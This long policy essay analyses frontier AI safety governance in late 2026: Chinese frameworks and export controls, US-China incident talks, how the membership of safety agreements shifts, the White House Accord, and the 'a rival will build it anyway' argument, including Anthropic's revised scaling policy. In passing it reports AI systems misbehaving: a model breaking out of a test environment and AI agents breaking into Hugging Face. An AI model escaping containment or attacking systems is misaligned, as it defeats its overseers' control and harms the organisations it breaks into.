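In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out red lines (outcomes that developers should never allow) and yellow lines (warning signs that call for stronger safeguards) and covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised, but no company has to adopt it.

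Unlike American law, Chinese law requires a company to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. The assessment deals mostly with content, such as political speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass it even if it were very good at breaking into computer networks.

Since introducing those rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, has not hurried to add binding laws. It instead updates a framework each year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is not binding, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The third version came out in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety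 in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

China's regulator can make rules quickly. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finished them in April and brought them into force on 15 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk therefore looks like a choice rather than a lack of capacity.

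### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and would require a licence to transfer the core technology of the most advanced models abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026).

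The licensing rules were open for comment until 15 November, but the requirement that companies register any export of a listed technology beforehand took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such an interim register and suggests that Beijing is gathering data before deciding what to license.

If Beijing enforced the ban strictly, it could stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models, as a deployment agreement would. That seems unlikely to happen often, because the draft offers automatic licensing for open-source AI. Some thresholds are also poor measures of danger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, is well under it but did much better on hacking tests, so another criterion would have to cover it.

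*China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that the export rules are a tool for control and leverage more than for safety. It notes that they cover chip design and large computing clusters, which carry no risk of misuse, and that foreigners could still pay to use the same models as a service. But a government that holds a veto over exports for economic reasons can also use it for safety.

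### Evidence of compliance

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry that works with the alliance, asked the 17 signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took this as a sign of serious intent but noted that the commitments were not binding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, with Mistral last. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments, and xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul ones, so signing either set is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

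Chinese developers changed their model releases more than their formal safety commitments in 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba also did not release the weights of its newest flagship model. The table combines these reports with the two lists of signatories.

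| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments (first 17) | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations of flaws before publishing its weights |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Withheld weights of newest Qwen flagship; reduced offensive cyber skills |
| Tencent | No | Yes | Removed some cyber functions from Hy4 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Failing grade from the Future of Life Institute |
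| Moonshot | No | No | Reduced offensive cyber skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Moonshot had signed neither list but still held back hacking skills. Ding and Anderson connect such restraint to the export proposal. Z.ai's review came two months before the proposal, though companies may have expected it. In July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the commerce ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, since customers then have to pay for access.

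Z.ai is the hardest case for the Seoul commitments because it signed them and then published a model with advanced hacking capabilities and safeguards that users could remove. The release did not necessarily break the commitments, because each signatory decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and a company that sets its threshold high enough can release almost anything without breaking them.

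The restraint is also recent and covers mainly cyberattacks. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

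### Beijing's reply to pacing

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the Global Times, a state newspaper, the commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's help while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

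Xiang's objection is strong. Amodei's rule limits any slowdown to the length of the American lead, so he wants that lead to be "as large as possible", as Qian quotes him. His slowdown depends on the chip controls, so he could not easily drop them to win Beijing over. A Chinese developer that supported the plan would help keep itself behind, with no clear benefit beyond a lower risk of disaster.

The ministry's reply does not show that Beijing objects to caution. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, warned at Davos against unchecked competition in AI and said that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a July speech in which President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and warned about how AI was advancing. Such statements require very little of a government that is behind in AI, but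 they keep talks possible, which a flat rejection would not have done.

### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They did not sign a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

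If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a fast way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

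Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. On the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Their next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

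The United States and China entered December with a promised channel, a dialogue and an unwritten understanding about military AI, none of which limits what a company may build or release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on releases, and that China has a similar problem. Even a dialogue that both presidents support could therefore struggle to produce lasting results.

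### Why Chinese firms might join or refuse

The government's attitude probably matters most. The industry ministry guides the alliance behind the 2024 commitments, and Singer notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies have good reason to sign what a ministry backs. Since the commerce ministry's reply to Amodei, they have had little reason to support an American plan for pacing. This makes it hard for a Western coalition to recruit them one at a time. But if Beijing agreed to something, it could bind all of them at once, including Moonshot and future companies.

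How much a developer gives up by joining an agreement depends on what the agreement covers. Testing takes fairly few resources, although moving researchers to safety work is harder for a small company, and DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. Developers would give up much more under thresholds that forbid publishing weights. ChinaTalk argues that openness won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at the expense of revenue, and a developer that gave it up would have to compete with American companies on performance alone.

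Chip restrictions make an agreement on pace especially difficult. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers are already moving more slowly than they would like. They might accept a common limit in exchange for more chips, but the extra chips would shrink the American lead that Amodei's plan depends on.

Chinese developers have an incentive to join safety commitments because doing so could help their reputation abroad. The 17 signatories described such promises as "key to earning the trust of the global community". Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, and a credible safety test by an outside institute would help it reassure foreign customers. Such a developer therefore has a reason to accept shared testing even if it rejects every limit on the pace of development.

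## New developers and the changing membership of safety agreements

An agreement among named companies binds only those companies, so its coverage changes as the industry changes. Of the ten developers that now make the strongest models, four were not building large language models at the start of 2023. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet, and Xiaomi, a phone maker, published its first MiMo model in 2025. A pact signed by every strong developer in January 2023 would therefore cover at most six of today's ten.

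### How a list goes out of date

Suppose that newcomers replace a share r of the strong developers each year, and that a share a of the newcomers sign. If the list covers a share c of the strong developers at the start, then after t years it covers

a + (c − a)(1 − r)ᵗ

Four newcomers among ten companies over four years gives an annual replacement rate, r, of about 12%. At that rate, a list that starts complete but adds no newcomers covers 60% of the strong developers after four years and 36% after eight. If half of the newcomers sign, it covers 80% after four years and 68% after eight. In the long run, coverage approaches a, the share of newcomers that sign, regardless of where it starts, so recruiting newcomers eventually matters more than having a complete first list. However, ten companies are a small sample, and entry may slow as training gets more expensive.

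Employees of AI companies sometimes leave to start new ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and OpenAI's promises do not bind those companies.

Mergers and hiring can move the people who build a company's models to a company that has not signed the same safety agreement. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive and most of its staff. Two months later, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft signed too, so the commitments still covered the staff who had moved. If a company outside the agreement had hired them, Inflection would still have been listed as a signatory, but the commitments would not have covered its former researchers.

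A member can also leave or change its mind. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, companies that join the industry body must promise to fund its safety work for at least three years. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so if that requirement applied to them, they could stop paying from May 2027.

### Membership in late 2026

The table lists five American and five Chinese companies as the strong developers. This selection is a judgement, and Tencent could reasonably have been included as an eleventh. The last three companies are newcomers that had each raised at least $2 billion by the end of 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, and Reflection AI builds open-weight models.

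| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No |
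| Thinking Machines | No | No | No |
| Reflection AI | No | No | No |
| **Share of the ten strong developers** | **40%** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **Share of all thirteen** | **31%** | **46%** | **38%** |

The Frontier Model Forum's other two members are Amazon and Microsoft. In September 2026, its news list showed no announcements of new members since May 2024. The Accord's sixth signatory is Nvidia, which publishes some models but mainly sells chips.

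The Seoul commitments and the Accord cover all five American companies, and the Forum covers four. The overall shares are low mostly because of Chinese companies that have not joined. The shares also count every developer equally, although the Chinese companies trail the American ones by six or seven months. Until they catch up, coverage for a limit on deployment is better than it appears from these shares.

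The Forum's admission rules help explain why it has stayed small. A new member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. These rules keep the Forum credible, but they exclude careless developers, whose membership would reduce risk the most. SpaceX could struggle to meet them, given xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute.

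In July, 37 organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools, according to Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. The founders included the newcomers Thinking Machines and Reflection, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Sharing tools requires no restraint, so the two newcomers' membership is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit on their own models. It does show that they will join an industry body whose aims suit them.

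### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The accord is one page long and has 308 words, by AI Central's count.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

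- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

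The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense "over time". These promises don't limit how capable a model may be, how fast a company may develop it or who may use it, so a signatory could keep all of them and still race. Like other safety practices, though, the four layers keep most of their value whatever outsiders do.

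Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord, according to Semafor and Politico reports described in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests at a White House lunch. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

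The Accord set no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal enforcement mechanism and noted that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but a company that misses the date still faces no stated penalty.

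Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir also attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon have joined other safety agreements, as both belong to the Forum and signed in Seoul. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

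The day after the signing, Zuckerberg praised the leaders of "every major American lab" for committing to these controls, in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The five strongest American developers did commit, but his description is accurate only if Microsoft, Amazon and the three newcomers don't count as major labs.

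The companies speak for those "training and deploying frontier models", but few companies train such models while many deploy them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It is unclear whether those deployers will adopt the Accord. The firm also warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on pacing, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against joining.

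### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

xAI started in 2023, the same year in which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum without it. In May 2024 it was among the first signatories of the Seoul commitments, along with much older companies such as IBM and Samsung (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists most of them). A newcomer can therefore join an international agreement within about a year of its founding, at least when a government is doing the inviting.

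SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. By July the business was called SpaceXAI and was preparing its first joint model with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, to compete with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*). SpaceX then bought Cursor too. Musk signed the Accord in September as the head of xAI. By 22 October the company was calling itself SpaceXSI in *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), and in December the White House listed the signatory as SpaceX.

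The White House evidently treats the promise as having passed to the parent company. That probably widened the Accord's coverage, because Cursor's maker had built its own model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and no safety agreement covered that work until a signatory bought the company. But SpaceX's board now has more to do under the Accord's fourth layer, since its independent committee would have to oversee AI models at a company that also launches rockets. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Working With Nvidia, Apollo* reports that in October investors were weighing the possibility of a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, in which case the committee could also have cars and robots to consider.

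The Seoul commitments are less clear. A company that changes its name and owner three years after its founding can let a promise lapse without anyone announcing it. A list of signatories could prevent this with a rule that whoever acquires a signatory's models takes on its commitments and must confirm them publicly within a fixed time.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024, about a month after the Seoul summit. By April 2025 investors had put about $3 billion into the company. It is not on any of the three lists in the table, or among the 37 founders of the Open Secure AI Alliance.

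The founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. said at the outset that safe superintelligence would be its first product and that it would do nothing else until then. The existing agreements fit such a company badly. The Accord's phrase "training and deploying" arguably leaves out a company that trains models but doesn't deploy them. The Forum would want published guidelines and a record of safety reviews that can delay a release, and a company with no releases has little evidence to offer. The Seoul commitments fit best, because they cover developing a model as well as deploying it, and companies could still join eight months after the summit.

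Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Safe Superintelligence's absence from these agreements matters. A laboratory that releases nothing adds no misuse risk unless someone steals its weights. It can still lose control of a system during training or internal use, and outsiders would have no public model to test for warning signs. The company's name and its founders' stated aims suggest that it takes the danger seriously, but so did the early statements of several companies now in the AI race. Calling it a holdout would imply that it declined an invitation to join, and there is no public sign that it received one.

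### Ways to define who is covered

An agreement can avoid some of these problems by describing its members instead of naming them. A small firm that fine-tunes a strong open-weight model (trains it a little further for its own purposes) is a useful test case for each description.

| Membership rule | Covers newcomers automatically | Main gap | Small firm that fine-tunes a strong open model |
|---|---|---|---|
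| Named firms | No | Everyone who arrives later | Missed |
| Training compute | Yes | Efficient training and distillation | Missed, unless the original training counts |
| Revenue | Only once they earn enough | Rich laboratories with no products | Missed |
| Measured capability | Yes, if someone tests them | Untested and internal models | Covered, if someone tests it |

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a compute rule gives early warning. China's draft export controls use 10²⁶ operations as one of their thresholds. But it is hard to decide whose operations count. Suppose an open-weight model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a small firm uses another 10²⁴ to make it better at hacking. If only the firm's own training counts, it is at a hundredth of the threshold. If the original training also counts, the rule covers the firm, but also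 a student who adjusts the same model over a weekend.

The threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in about two years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match what takes 10²⁶ today. Distillation shortens that time further for developers following the leaders.

Lawmakers like revenue limits because accountants can check them and they spare small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence could pass any capability threshold while earning nothing, and a revenue limit could cover a large bank that only uses AI. A single transaction made xAI part of a much larger company without changing its models.

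Measured capability comes closest to what an agreement is meant to control. Z.ai more than doubled a model's score on a hacking test by training it further, and a capability rule would have registered the change even if the extra compute was modest. However, somebody has to run the tests, and the results arrive only after the model exists. A developer can also miss an ability that a better-equipped tester would find.

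The capability level at which a safety agreement applies can be relative or fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes a model that matches the leading one six months later, even though it could do the same harm. A fixed level would include that model, but as capability spreads it would cover more companies every year, and an agreement that started with six members might need sixty.

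Combining the rules would close most of the gaps. Compute could determine who must give notice before a large training run, and capability tests could determine what a company must do afterwards. The original developer of an open-weight model is much easier to reach than the thousands of people who might modify it, so it makes sense for that developer to train the model further on dangerous tasks and test it before publishing the weights. A firm that fine-tuned an older model in private would still escape the rules, unless it bought its computing from a provider that reported large or suspicious jobs.

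## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

When critics ask a developer to hold back, it often answers that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Anthropic gave a version of this answer in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training models that it could not make safe. The argument has three premises:

- Timing: if we step back, a rival will build the system at about the same time.
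- Danger: the rival's version will be at least as dangerous as ours.
- No other effects: stepping back changes nothing else that matters.

If all three are true, stepping back does no good. If the rival is more careless, it does harm.

### Beans, chemists and bombers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He considers a scientist who thinks his country should not research chemical weapons but takes a job doing so because someone else will if he doesn't. If that excuse works, Glover writes, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not cover, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer. Yet Glover judged actions by their consequences, and he found the excuse hard to refute on those terms. Asking "what if everyone did that?" didn't help, because a country that disarmed on that basis, ignoring how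 others would react, might be destroyed.

One of Glover's replies concerns small contributions. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, each clearly harms one villager. If each takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but everybody still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm, rather than none. This answers a developer who says that it speeds up the race too little to matter, but not one who says that a rival would take its place exactly, because the total harm would then be the same without it.

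When someone else would do the work anyway, Glover looks at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can do useful research instead and can campaign against the weapons without seeming a hypocrite. His refusal may also make it slightly easier for colleagues to refuse. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He concedes that side effects will not always justify refusing, since an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

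Bernard Williams had invented such a person two years earlier. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, opposes chemical warfare but is offered a job at a laboratory that researches it. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more eagerly. Under utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the best total outcome, George should accept, according to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*. Williams thought this made George answerable for what other people do and required him to abandon his integrity, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains. Glover replied that people who keep their hands clean often leave someone else worse off. Integrity is therefore a better reason for an engineer to resign than for a company to withdraw, if its withdrawal would expose the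 public to more danger.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argued that people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong share responsibility for it even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the crews who bombed Dresden, a city that would have burned even if any single aircraft had been absent. On this view, developers cannot defend building a system by saying that a rival would build it anyway. However, the principle applies only if the shared project is wrong, and AI developers deny that theirs is.

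George's case also differs from AI in a way that weakens the developers' argument. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the eager candidate out by taking it. The number of AI developers isn't fixed, so a careful company that enters the race usually adds a competitor instead of replacing one.

### A leader three months ahead

Suppose the leading developer could build a powerful new system with a 5% chance of catastrophic failure. If it steps back, the next developer builds one three months later with an 8% chance. If only the first system matters, stepping back adds 3 percentage points of risk. For stepping back to reduce risk instead, the three extra months of preparation would have to bring the rival's risk below 5%, a cut of more than three-eighths. If preparation lowers the risk by a constant proportion each month, that proportion would have to be more than about 14.5%.

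Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If 18 months halved it, then at the same rate a three-month delay would lower an 8% risk only to about 7.1%. That reduction would be too small to justify waiting, so the leader should go ahead.

Delay also postpones whatever good the system would do, but a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh that loss. About 60 million people die each year, so a three-month delay would lead to at most about 15 million deaths, even if the system would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 0.2 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation.

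The calculation so far leaves out the rival's risk when the leader goes first. If the rival will build its system anyway, as the argument assumes, its 8% risk comes on top of the leader's 5%. The table assumes that the two risks are independent and that the three months are worth nothing.

| What the leader's system does to the rival's risk | Total risk if the leader goes ahead | Total risk if it steps back |
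|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Halves it | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Nothing | 12.6% | 8.0% |

Going ahead is safer only if the leader's system cuts the risk from the rival's system by about 60%, from 8% to 3.2%. That might happen if the leader used its system to defend everyone else, or if the rival copied its safety methods. It might also happen if the first system gave its owner enough power to stop the others, though that would be alarming in itself. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore explain how arriving first makes later systems safer.

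### Timing and danger

The timing premise is strongest among the leading American companies, which are only about two months apart. It is weaker for companies further behind, because they learn from the leaders and would probably slow down if the leaders did.

The danger premise depends on a comparison that every company makes in its own favour. If both developers had a 5% risk, any useful preparation would justify stepping back, even in the version where only the first system matters. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the 3-point gap in risk, and the company that estimates the gap benefits from finding one. Companies can't all be more careful than their rivals. Their records don't settle the question either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, a leader.

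### Restraint that spread

The premise that stepping back has no other effects is the weakest of the three. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She notes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, he was imprisoned, and no race followed. Grace also mentions that a small group of scientists started the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

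The history of biological weapons offers evidence both for and against this argument. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and countries began signing a treaty banning them in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The American decision probably still did more good than harm, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

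These cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but weaker evidence about AI, because restraint is easier when a technology repels people or earns little money. Grace acknowledges that some of the weapons on her list may not have been useful.

Critics also argue that going ahead makes the race worse. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that he finds even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard (2026) suggests in *The Race to What?* that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. He nonetheless agrees with Amodei that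 the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic began

OpenAI's founders made almost exactly this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's 2018 charter accepted that, by this reasoning, a developer has no reason to race a safe rival. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

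Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, had a different argument. Amodei writes that the company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without Anthropic, through a race to the top in which other companies copy its safety techniques and practices. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Because his argument depends on Anthropic changing what other companies do, he cannot also claim that its absence would change nothing. Anthropic lowers the risk only if its good influence on rivals outweighs the speed it adds, and nobody has measured either.

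### The change to Anthropic's policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A footnote rejected the argument about rivals, stating that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

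Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do useful safety work. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

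The two remaining promises to delay both depend on competitors and apply to models that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

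The first promise would rarely apply while rivals are two months behind, and the policy does not define how long a "significant" lead is. In the worked example, a leader three months ahead could probably conclude that it did not have to delay. A single careless competitor can cancel the second promise, which gives one outsider a great deal of influence over what Anthropic has to do.

The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use the argument about rivals quietly. If the company judges that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because other companies pose similar dangers, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the trust that appoints some of its directors must approve the decision to go ahead.

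Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". An earlier review, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had argued that the original never strictly required a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still choose to pause, and in November it delayed a training run although nothing in the policy appears to have required it. The change mainly removed outsiders' ability to hold Anthropic to a pause it does not want.

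The 2023 policy may also be an example of restraint spreading from one company to others. In its explanation of the change, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was promoting the same idea, as one of its collaborators recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so the other companies might have acted without Anthropic's example. Even if they did follow Anthropic, they copied a written framework, and nobody yet knows whether they would copy a costly pause.

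### Can it excuse anything?

Every developer can make this argument about its rivals. If all of them are right, they all race, as in the prisoner's dilemma between firms A and B. A company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that is no reason to oppose an agreement that would stop everyone.

Anthropic's best defence is that an unconditional promise can become impossible to keep. Its existing safeguards were manageable, but it says the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Pausing until such safeguards exist would in practice mean leaving the frontier for an unknown period. Anthropic says it could have kept the old pledge on paper by defining the higher safety levels so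 that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. If its models are safer and its research helps others, its departure could leave the world worse off.

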